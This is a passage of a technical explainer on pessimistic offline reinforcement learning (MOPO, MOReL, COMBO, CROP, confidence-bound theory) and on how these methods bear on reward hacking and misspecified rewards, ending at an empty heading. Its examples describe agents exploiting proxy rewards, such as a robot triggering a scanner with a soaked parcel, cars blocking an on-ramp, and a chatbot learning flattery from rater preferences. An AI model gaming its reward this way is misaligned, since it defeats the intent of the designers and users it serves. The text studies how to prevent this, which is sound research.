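$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d^{\pi}}\big[G(s,a)\big]$$

where $\hat d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure inside the model. This is nearly the same formula as the one for a faulty reward, and it creates the same incentive. Training raises the return in the model, and one way to do that is to visit states and actions where $G$ is large. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot will land on its feet after a dive, the policy will learn to dive.

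*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) reports this in a learner trained without pessimism. The learner's policies for three simulated robots improved at first, but after a few hundred updates their real performance could drop quickly.

### A penalty that grows with the model's error

MOPO trains the policy in the learned model on a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

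Here $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that error is penalised. With the right $u$ and $\lambda$, the penalised return is a lower bound on the policy's true return.

The proof measures model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Assume that $u(s,a)$ is at least this distance between $\hat T$ and $T$ for every state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, all values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Misplacing a probability of at most $u$ can then change the expected value of the next state by at most $u\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this is also a limit on the size of $G$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ gives

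$$\text{real return} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[r - \gamma G\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[r - \lambda u\big]$$

The learner can compute the right-hand side without running the policy, because the average is over states visited in the model.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the best penalised return does nearly as well as any policy the model predicts accurately. Its real return is at least that of any other policy minus $2\lambda$ times the other policy's accumulated $u$. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the other policy's return by $\lambda$ times its accumulated $u$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The behaviour policy's accumulated $u$ should be small because the model was trained on its data, so MOPO should at least come close to matching that policy.

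The guarantee requires a true upper bound on the model's error, and nobody has one for a neural network. In practice, Yu and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five that predicted held-out transitions best. Each network outputs a mean and a spread for the next state, and $u$ is the largest spread among the five. This measure also includes randomness in the environment. After a million recorded tosses of a fair coin, the predicted spread is still large even though the model's error is close to zero. MOPO can therefore penalise a gamble whose odds the model has learned accurately.

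The weight $\lambda$ is also a practical choice. The theory would set it at 99 for a discount of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1. The experiments used weights between 0.5 and 5, which Yu and colleagues mostly selected by comparing final performance in the simulator. These weights can't be compared directly with 99 because the practical $u$ is not a total variation distance. The lower bound therefore motivates the algorithm but isn't guaranteed to hold for the version used in the experiments.

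### Two routes for a delivery robot

A delivery robot can take a corridor or a ramp. The corridor route takes five steps and the parcel arrives late, for a reward of 6. The ramp route takes three steps and the parcel arrives on time, for a reward of 10. A failed delivery earns 0. The model predicts that both routes always succeed, but there are few records of the ramp. The bound on the model's error is 0.5 for the step on the ramp and 0.01 for every other step. There is no discounting, and values lie between 0 and 10, so the argument above gives $\lambda = 10$.

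| Route | Return in the model | Total $u$ | Penalised return, $\lambda = 10$ | Penalised return, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Ramp | 10 | 0.52 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

Without a penalty, the robot takes the ramp. It switches to the corridor when the penalty weight $\lambda$ reaches about 8.5, so at $\lambda = 10$ it takes the corridor. The bound of 0.5 is compatible with the robot falling off the ramp half the time, in which case the penalty has prevented a mistake, and also with it crossing safely 95% of the time, in which case the penalty has lowered its score by more than 3 points.

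### What the penalty bought in experiments

The clearest test of MOPO used tasks that the data did not show. Yu and colleagues took records of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward to include height, so the robot had to learn to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017. Without the penalty, the same algorithm averaged −981, and its results varied enormously between runs. In a similar task, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees from records of running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it.

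The penalty did not change the average return on the ordinary HalfCheetah data, where the policy had less need to go beyond the recorded data. It also couldn't make up for missing data. When the four-legged robot had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO's return was 841, less than half that of the best recorded episode.

MOPO also did poorly on some datasets where imitating the data would have been enough. On data from a mix of expert and partly trained policies for the one-legged Hopper, it scored 23.7, against 56.0 for unpenalised MBPO and 111.9 for behavioural cloning. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match the expert performance in its data. Yu and colleagues suggest that data with little variety in its actions makes it hard to learn a model that generalises.

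### Stopping at the edge of the known

MOReL labels each state-action pair as known or unknown instead of applying a graded penalty. For known pairs, the learned model determines the next state and the agent receives the usual reward. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

In the theory, a pair is known if the total variation distance between the model and reality is guaranteed to be at most some tolerance $\epsilon$. Leaving aside errors about where episodes start, a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its real return by at most

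$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. Small errors add up over long horizons. At a discount of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an excess of about 20 when returns can range from −100 to 100.

The boundary can also make a good policy look bad. If a policy first meets an unknown pair after 100 steps, HALT can lower its estimated return by as much as 73 on the same scale. If that happens after 500 steps, HALT can lower it by at most 1.3, because rewards that late are heavily discounted.

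In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions. They treated a pair as unknown if this disagreement exceeded a threshold, set at the average disagreement on the dataset plus some number of standard deviations. At zero standard deviations, the learner treats even some recorded pairs as unknown. At the highest setting they considered, it treats every recorded pair as known, along with any unrecorded pair on which the networks disagree by no more than their largest disagreement on the dataset. Raising the threshold further would eventually make the learner treat every pair as known, which would remove the pessimism. Kidambi and colleagues too tuned their settings by running policies in the real environment.

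Four networks trained on the same records may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their predictions would then agree, and MOReL would label the state-action pair as known. This doesn't seem to have done much damage in the experiments, since returns in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real ones.

### A graded penalty or a hard stop

Yu and colleagues argue for the graded penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar territory. In the delivery example, a hard stop with a threshold of 0.1 rules out the ramp, whatever lies beyond it. With a threshold of 0.6, the ramp carries no penalty and the robot takes it.

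A hard stop also does not penalise small errors that add up. A 50-step route with an error bound of 0.09 per step would pass the lower threshold with no deduction, while the graded penalty at $\lambda = 10$ would subtract 45 and rule it out.

But a large enough reward can outweigh a graded penalty. If on-time delivery earned a reward of 100, the robot would take the ramp even at the higher $\lambda$ that the theory would then require. That is the right decision if the reward is correct, since a 48% chance of 100 is worth far more than 6. But if the reward is a proxy that is wrong beyond the ramp, the 100 may be an error. A hard stop discards everything the model predicts beyond the boundary, however large the predicted reward, so it is the safer design when the reward is in doubt.

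The size of the negative reward matters too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's absorbing state but gives it a reward of zero. This deters an agent that expects positive reward from continuing. If every step has a negative reward, however, entering the absorbing state could give a higher return than continuing, so the agent would learn to seek out unknown states.

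Experiments don't settle which design is better. MOReL averaged 64 over twelve D4RL datasets and MOPO averaged 37, but the two also differ in how they train the policy and how far they run the model. MOPO did better on the jumping task, and MOReL did slightly better on running at an angle. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the reward penalty and early termination as parts that a designer can combine.

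### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO* (2021), compared MOPO's $u$ with the true model error on the jumping and angled-running tasks and found that it predicted the error poorly. This undermines the lower bound, but it may not explain MOPO's scores. In the original MOPO experiments, a version that used the true error as its penalty did no better on the jumping task, scoring 3,819 against 4,017 for standard MOPO.

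COMBO drops $u$ and extends CQL to generated states. It lowers the values of states and actions that the policy visits in the model and raises those in the dataset. With a table of values, each backup becomes

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

where $y$ is the Bellman target, $\rho$ is the share of generated experience at that pair, $d$ is its share of the dataset, and $d_f$ is its share of the mixture used for training. If the mixture is half recorded and half generated by the current policy, a pair that appears only in generated experience loses $2\alpha$. A pair that is equally common in both loses nothing. COMBO therefore covers the unfamiliar states that CQL's penalty misses, but the deduction depends on how rare a pair is in the data and not on how well the model predicts it.

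COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task. In another test, the recorded data showed a robot arm opening a door, and the new reward was for closing it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and MOReL 43%. Yu and colleagues also chose COMBO's settings without testing policies in the real environment. They picked the settings that gave generated pairs the lowest values relative to recorded ones.

CROP, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, puts the pessimism into the reward before policy training begins. It fits a reward function $\hat r$ by minimising

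$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big)^2 + \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}\,\hat r(s,\bar a)\Big]$$

where the actions $\bar a$ are random. The first term keeps the learned reward close to the recorded one, and the second pushes down the reward of random actions. Recorded actions resist the push because the first term holds them in place. The result, apart from a factor of 2 that the weight $\alpha$ can absorb, is

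$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

with $\mu$ the probability of the action under uniform random choice and $\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy.

In the earlier example with two actions, A made up 90% of the records with an average of 5, and B made up 10% with an average of 8. At $\alpha = 1$, CROP lowers A to 4.4 and B to 3, so the agent takes A. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it lowers them to 4.7 and 5.5, so the agent takes B. With a very large $\alpha$, the agent always takes the most common action.

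An action with no records would get a reward of minus infinity, so Li and colleagues limit the output to the range of rewards in the dataset. They also fit the reward only at recorded states, so in a state the model generates, the size of the deduction depends on how the network generalises.

The table gives D4RL scores for all four methods, each from its own paper.

| Dataset | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | CROP |
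|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 11.7 | 53.6 | 17.9 | 31.8 |
| Hopper, training history | 67.5 | 93.6 | 89.5 | 99.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained and expert data | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.1 | 107.5 |
| Two-legged walker, partly trained policy | 17.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 95.4 |
| Average of twelve datasets | 37 | 64 | 67 | 79 |

Newer methods have higher averages, but each team tuned its own method and copied the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. Two other model-based methods in Li and colleagues' comparison did about as well as CROP, with averages of 79 and 80. CROP's weight also varied fifty-fold between datasets, and choosing it without online evaluation remains future work.

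### A predictable outcome can still be unwanted

All of these scores measure how much of the given reward the agent collected. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL assume the reward function is known. In the jumping task, for instance, the penalty discouraged movements that the model predicted with a large spread, but the learner used the height reward as given, even at heights that no recorded robot had reached.

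In MOPO and MOReL, $u$ therefore measures uncertainty about what will happen, not about whether the outcome is wanted. The delivery robot's reward might depend on a scanner at the customer's door, which the robot can trigger while leaving the parcel in the rain. If the dataset contains thousands of such deliveries, the model will predict the soaked parcel almost perfectly. The disagreement between networks will be close to zero, and the robot will collect the full proxy reward with hardly any penalty. More records of the same kind would reduce the penalty further.

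Conversely, the penalty would discourage the robot from taking a new route that is hard to predict, even if the scanner at the end of it works properly.

In MOPO's practical version, however, the networks predict the reward as well as the next state. Yu and colleagues explain that the theory extends to an unknown reward if $u$ also bounds the error in predicting it. But the networks learn to predict the reward recorded in the dataset. If a scanner always gives a reward of 10 for a soaked parcel, that reward is easy to predict but still wrong. CROP has the same limitation even though it acts on the reward directly, because it fits the recorded reward and makes its smallest deductions for the most common actions.

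These methods could still indirectly protect a proxy reward from exploitation. If designers had checked the reward on the situations in the dataset, a policy that stayed near the data would also stay near states where the reward could be trusted. This protection would fail wherever the data included situations in which the reward was wrong.

Guarding the reward itself requires a second quantity, $w(s,a)$, which is at least as large as the amount by which the proxy exceeds the true reward. The lower-bound argument then carries over, with $\lambda$ set by the range of the true reward:

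$$\text{true return} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[r - \lambda u - w\big]$$

Recorded transitions provide evidence about $u$ because they show what the environment did. Evidence about $w$ must come from elsewhere, such as human judgements of the outcomes or, less directly, disagreement among several reward models. A dataset labelled only by the proxy contains no evidence about $w$, however large it is.

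## What pessimism guarantees, and what carries over to rewards

Under the right assumptions, the penalties described so far turn an estimate of a policy's return into a lower bound. But if this bound is far too low for the good policies, the policy with the highest bound may be a bad one. The theory of pessimism provides a limit on how much an agent can lose this way, and the limit depends on the uncertainty about a single policy. Much of the argument applies to any function that an agent maximises, including a faulty reward.

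### One good policy is enough

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the best-known version of the theorem. The agent acts for $H$ steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it estimates the value of each action from the data, subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, raises any negative result to 0, and picks the action with the highest result. The margins must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its margin. An estimate minus such a margin is called a lower confidence bound.

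Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy and $\hat\pi$ for the policy the algorithm returns. Whenever the margins hold,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Jin and colleagues state this bound for the best policy, but it holds for any policy $\pi$. The agent does worse than $\pi$ by at most twice the total margin along $\pi$'s path.

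The factor of 2 arises as it did for MOPO. The algorithm never overestimates the value of the policy it chooses, and it underestimates the comparison policy's value by at most twice the margin per step. It chooses the policy with the higher estimate, so the comparison policy's true value can exceed the chosen policy's by at most the underestimate.

If the margins along a good ten-step policy average 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.4 out of a possible 10 compared with that policy. Margins on other policies don't affect this bound, even if they are 0.5 at every step.

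Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the same idea through coverage. Their $C^\pi$ is the coverage ratio from earlier, the largest value of $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, where $\mu(s,a)$ is a pair's share of the data. With $N$ transitions, a pair has about $N\mu(s,a)$ records, so a typical margin is $c/\sqrt{N\mu(s,a)}$ for some constant $c$. The average margin along the policy's path is then

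$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{N\mu(s,a)}} \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi}{N}}\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{d^\pi(s,a)} \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\pi}{N}}$$

where $S$ is the number of pairs the policy visits. The first step uses $\mu \ge d^\pi/C^\pi$, and the second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Without pessimism, the corresponding guarantee uses the largest ratio over *all* policies, which can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Jiang and Xie's example is a tree in which each sequence of choices leads to a different place. With 20 choices between two actions, there are about a million paths. In any dataset, some path makes up at most a millionth of the data, so the largest ratio is at least a million. But if the dataset consists of an expert repeatedly taking one good path, the ratio for that path is 1.

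These bounds are more useful for identifying what matters than for choosing the size of a dataset. For a discount factor of 0.99, 100 states and a ratio of 10, the upper bound proved by Rashidinejad and colleagues is roughly 100 billion transitions to get within 10% of the largest possible return, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound, which no method can beat, is about 9 million. The upper bound is loose partly because of how the margins are set. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that margins based only on counts are too pessimistic, because they allow for outcomes that vary over the whole possible range. Margins based on the observed variance shrink when outcomes are consistent.

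### A worked example with two arms

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with one state, where each action, called an arm, gives a random reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data contains 100 samples of arm A, with an average of 0.6, and 4 samples of arm B, with an average of 0.9. The margin for each arm is 1 divided by the square root of its number of samples.

| Arm | Samples | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
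|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The upper bound for B would be 1.4, but no reward exceeds 1. An agent that chooses by average reward takes B, while a pessimistic agent takes A.

If A is the better arm, the pessimistic agent loses nothing. If the averages are exactly right, it loses 0.3 on every decision and never finds out, because it cannot try B again. Three more samples of B with the same average would have raised B's lower bound to 0.52 and changed the agent's choice. The theorem helps little here, because when B is the best arm it limits the loss to twice B's margin, which is 1, and no loss on this scale can be larger.

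The margin is not especially cautious either. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can fall from the true mean, each arm's lower bound can be wrong up to 14% of the time. For both intervals to hold with 95% probability, the formula used by Rashidinejad and colleagues gives a margin of about $1.48/\sqrt{n}$. This wider margin lowers A's bound to 0.45 and B's to 0.16, so the agent still takes A.

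Pessimism maximises the reward the agent is sure to get if the intervals hold, so it picks A, which guarantees 0.5, over B, which guarantees 0.4. This does not minimise the largest possible loss relative to the better action. An agent that takes A can lose as much as 0.5, when A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1, while one that takes B can lose at most 0.3, when A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4. Jiang and Xie also draw this distinction, and point out that randomising can reduce the largest possible loss. Here, an agent that takes A with probability 0.375 loses at most about 0.19 on average.

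Picking the arm with the highest average reward does much worse when there are many rarely tried arms. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example where the best arm always pays 0.5 and every other arm pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contains one sample from each of 20 such arms, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of them paid 1 and looks best. The agent then picks an arm that pays only 0.25 on average. More data on the best arm doesn't help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 samples, there is a bandit problem where the best arm makes up over 90% of the data, yet picking by average reward loses close to 0.3.

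### The worst case doesn't single out pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether such results show that pessimism is the right rule. They studied rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero means going by averages. With the sample counts fixed, no rule can guarantee a loss much below $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the count of the least-sampled arm. Xiao and colleagues proved that every $\alpha$ within a certain range on either side of zero achieves this, up to a logarithmic factor.

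Under either rule, the agent's mistakes come from the least-sampled arm. An optimistic agent may choose a bad arm whose few sampled rewards happened to be high, while a pessimistic agent may never choose a good arm because it has so few samples. In simulations with 100 arms, the pessimistic rule did best when the data came mostly from a good arm, and the optimistic rule did best when the data covered the poor arms well but included very few samples of the good ones.

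This is compatible with the optimality claims of Jin and Rashidinejad and their colleagues because the two sides use different standards. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case over problems in which the data covers the best arm to a given degree, whereas Xiao and colleagues let any arm be the best, including one with four samples. The case for pessimism therefore assumes that the data contains good behaviour. Even by the first standard, copying the most common arm can compete with pessimism. When the best arm makes up more than half the data, the error from copying shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset.

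Xiao and colleagues showed that a finer standard doesn't settle the matter in general, because no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem. They then proposed a weighted criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's value if we already knew which arm was best. In the two-arm example, this difficulty is about 0.1 if A is best and 0.5 if B is best, so a loss of 0.3 counts as 3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The pessimistic rule keeps this weighted loss below a slowly growing limit, while the other rules can exceed any such limit.

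Whether to accept that weighting depends on which mistakes one considers excusable. A more practical argument for pessimism is that it more often gives the better upper bound on loss when there are many arms. If 5 of 10 arms, chosen at random, have plenty of data and the rest have one sample each, the pessimistic rule has a better bound than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms the figure is 50%. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, add that most real tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, so a policy that the data barely covers is probably bad.

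### An inequality that covers faulty rewards

Buckman and colleagues also prove a result about maximising any stand-in for what one really wants. Let $J$ be the true return, $\hat J$ the stand-in and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest $\hat J$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\big] + \max_{\pi'}\big[\hat J(\pi') - J(\pi')\big]$$

This follows from $\hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi)$. Errors affect the two brackets differently. Overestimates matter for every policy, while underestimates matter only for the comparison policy, and the agent may choose whichever comparison gives the best bound. For example, a stand-in that overrates one terrible policy may lead the agent to it even if it is right about 999 others, but underrating 999 policies does no harm if the stand-in is right about the best one.

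The inequality holds whatever the cause of the error. In offline learning, $\hat J$ is wrong because the data is thin. In reward hacking, $\hat J$ may be an exact calculation of how much proxy reward a policy will collect. Take the reward margin $w(s,a)$ from the previous section, now as a limit on errors in either direction, and suppose the agent maximises the proxy minus $w$. If the agent knows the environment, the argument behind the main theorem gives

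$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[w(s,a)\big]$$

The agent would therefore do nearly as well as any policy that stays where the proxy is reliable. Designers would only need a reward that is right along the path of one good policy, and a margin that is large enough everywhere else.

The full guarantee requires that whole margin. Buckman and colleagues show that if the penalty is halved, the bound still includes half of the largest uncertainty about any policy.

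The table sets out what each part of the theory becomes when the error is in the reward.

| Offline learning | Reward model | Designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset of transitions | Human comparisons between outputs | Situations the designer tested or imagined |
| Behaviour policy | The policy that produced the compared outputs | The behaviour the designer had in mind |
| Error: estimated value minus true value | Predicted reward minus true reward | Formula minus true reward |
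| Coverage: how well the data represents what the new policy does | How well the comparisons determine the new policy's reward | How far the new policy stays in the tested situations |
| Penalty: margin from counts, variance or disagreement between networks | Margin from the rewards that fit the comparisons | Margin that someone has to supply |

The middle column can be made exact. The right-hand column has gaps.

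### Learning from comparisons

A reward model is fitted to a finite dataset, so the statistics of the bandit example apply to it too. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a policy optimised for the best-fitting reward can fail in cases where a pessimistic one comes close to the best possible rate, provided the data has enough coverage. That analysis covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks.

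Their data consists of pairs of trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions, with a record of which one a person preferred. A common assumption is that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_0$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r$ is the true reward. Zhan and colleagues find the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. They then keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack of that maximum. This confidence set contains the true reward with high probability. The algorithm returns the policy with the best result under the least favourable reward in the set:

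$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{ref}}[r(\tau)]\Big)$$

Suppose a chatbot can give ordinary answers, answers with worked steps, or flattering answers. Raters preferred worked steps to ordinary answers in 73 of 100 comparisons, and flattery to ordinary answers in 4 of 5. Under the best-fitting reward, worked steps score 0.99 above ordinary answers and flattery scores 1.39 above them. With a slack of 2, under the least favourable reward for each, worked steps score 0.56 above ordinary answers and flattery scores 0.56 below them. If the chatbot must always answer in the same way, the best-fitting reward favours flattery and the pessimistic rule favours worked steps.

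The formula's second term, the average reward of a reference policy, is needed because comparisons only reveal differences in reward. Adding 100 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, so the "lowest reward consistent with the data" has no meaning without a fixed zero point. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons as the reference. The reference then scores exactly 0 under every reward in the set, so with high probability the chosen policy scores at least 0 under the true reward, which means it is no worse than the policy that produced the data.

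Zhan and colleagues' bound on the loss has the familiar form. It shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows as the data covers the comparison policy less well. But coverage is harder to achieve here, because people judge whole trajectories. If a policy takes each of ten actions twice as often as the data does, it produces the whole trajectory $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as often. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps isn't enough in general, because in some problems the loss stays large however many comparisons there are.

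The bound also depends on how lopsided the judgements can be. When one output is far better than another, raters nearly always agree, so it is hard to tell from their choices how large the gap is. If the range of possible rewards widens from 1 to 5, the bound requires about 870 times as many comparisons, other things being equal. The exact algorithm is hard to compute in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty term in practice.

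All of this assumes that the class of reward functions contains the true reward and that people's choices follow it. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes offline learning without such an exact fit as poorly understood. In the chatbot example, suppose the raters like flattery but the designers don't want it. After 10,000 comparisons with the same 80% preference, the least favourable reward puts flattery 1.34 above ordinary answers. The pessimistic rule now selects flattery too, because the confidence set has narrowed around the raters' preferences rather than the designers'.

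### What a designed reward lacks

A designed reward is a formula with no record of the situations in which anyone checked it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) discusses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. A designer might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The formula still returns a speed when the cars have blocked an on-ramp, and nothing in it distinguishes that situation from ordinary traffic.

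A bandit algorithm can count the samples of each arm, but a reward formula has no such samples. Two designers could write the same formula after testing it in different cities, so the set of trusted states can't be determined from the code alone. It has to come from another source, such as the designer's notes, a log of tests, or an inference from the environments the designer had in mind, as in inverse reward design.

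Even if the trusted states are known, the errors inside them behave differently from sampling errors. If a formula gives some state a reward that is 0.2 too high, the reward is 0.2 too high on every visit. A margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls below 0.2 after 25 visits and reaches 0.1 after 100, so a pessimistic agent that counts visits grows more confident in a reward that is still wrong. The occupancy bound that Laidlaw and colleagues derive reflects this, because its error term depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, not on a sample size.

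Buckman and colleagues distinguish penalties based on uncertainty, which shrink as data accumulates, from penalties on distance from the behaviour policy, which don't. They tested both in a small grid world with up to 200,000 transitions, collected by a policy that acted at random half the time. As the data grew, the uncertainty penalty approached the best possible result, but the distance penalty did not. They concluded that research should move away from distance penalties. That criticism is sound for value estimates, but a penalty that doesn't shrink with more data is an advantage if the reward has a fixed error.

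The remaining gap is what value to assign where there is no evidence. In the bandit algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues, an arm with no samples gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. Rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, so the resulting lower bound of −1 is below every possible reward, and the agent avoids that arm. Jin and colleagues can likewise stop lowering their estimates at 0, because no policy can earn less.

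The zero of a designed reward is often arbitrary. If ordinary steps have negative rewards and unchecked states default to 0, the agent is drawn to unchecked states, just as it would be to an absorbing state worth 0. A very low default causes the opposite problem. Suppose a self-driving car loses 1,000 points for a collision and the default for an unchecked state is −10,000. The car will choose to crash on a familiar road over turning onto an unfamiliar one. To set the default, the designer has to decide how bad the unknown is compared with specific known harms, and the theory provides no way to do that. The reference term in preference learning suggests a partial solution: score every policy relative to a trusted one. Zero then means doing as well as the trusted policy, but the designer still has to decide how far below zero an unchecked state should be.

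### Are missing coverage and a wrong reward different problems?

Laidlaw and colleagues write that their work on reward hacking only superficially resembles offline reinforcement learning and that the settings are "fundamentally different". In offline learning the problem is that the data lacks coverage, whereas in reward hacking the reward function itself is misspecified. They leave open whether offline algorithms might prevent reward hacking anyway.

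They are right that more data or a better model wouldn't fix a misspecified reward. An offline agent with unlimited data on every state and action would have correct value estimates and no need for pessimism. But an agent rewarded for average speed would still block the on-ramp even with a perfect model of traffic, and the better model would help it do so.

The distinction is less sharp when it comes to where the failures occur. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the states and actions of a base policy but may differ from it by any amount elsewhere. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so an agent that blocks one is far outside the behaviour that made speed a reasonable proxy. An agent confined to ordinary driving wouldn't do this, just as an offline agent confined to its data avoids unsupported actions. The definition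 also includes learned rewards, and for those the two problems overlap, since a reward model can be wrong about an output because the comparisons it was trained on contained nothing like it.

So the difference matters most for the margin, because a designer cannot tell from the data when the margin for a designed reward is too low.

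## Inferring where a designed reward can be trusted

A designed reward comes with no record of where it was checked, so a pessimistic agent has no basis for setting a margin. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed deriving the missing uncertainty from the environment the designer had in mind. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. If the designer was thinking only of grass and dirt, the value the formula gives lava is no evidence about whether a robot should cross lava.

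### From one reward to a distribution over rewards

The method assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. Write $\phi(\xi)$ for the feature totals of a trajectory $\xi$ and $\theta$ for the weights, so the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer has true weights $\theta^*$ in mind but writes down proxy weights $\tilde\theta$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of a robot that optimises the proxy there. The likelihood of the proxy is then

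$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, \theta^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

In words, a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in training that scores well under the true reward. The number $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. At $\beta = 0$ every proxy is equally likely, and at a high $\beta$ the designer nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

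$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \int \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top\phi_{\theta'}\big)\,d\theta'$$

$P(\theta)$ is the prior, and $\phi_{\theta'}$ is what $\tilde\phi$ would have been if the designer had written $\theta'$ instead. Without $Z(\theta)$, a reward that scores everything highly would look likely just because it scores the observed behaviour highly.

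Computing $Z(\theta)$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first plans for a finite sample of proxies and adds up the results. The second replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories. This gives the same posterior as a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In this version, the robot computes how the proxy would make it behave in training, then infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times.

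### Terrain that was missing from training

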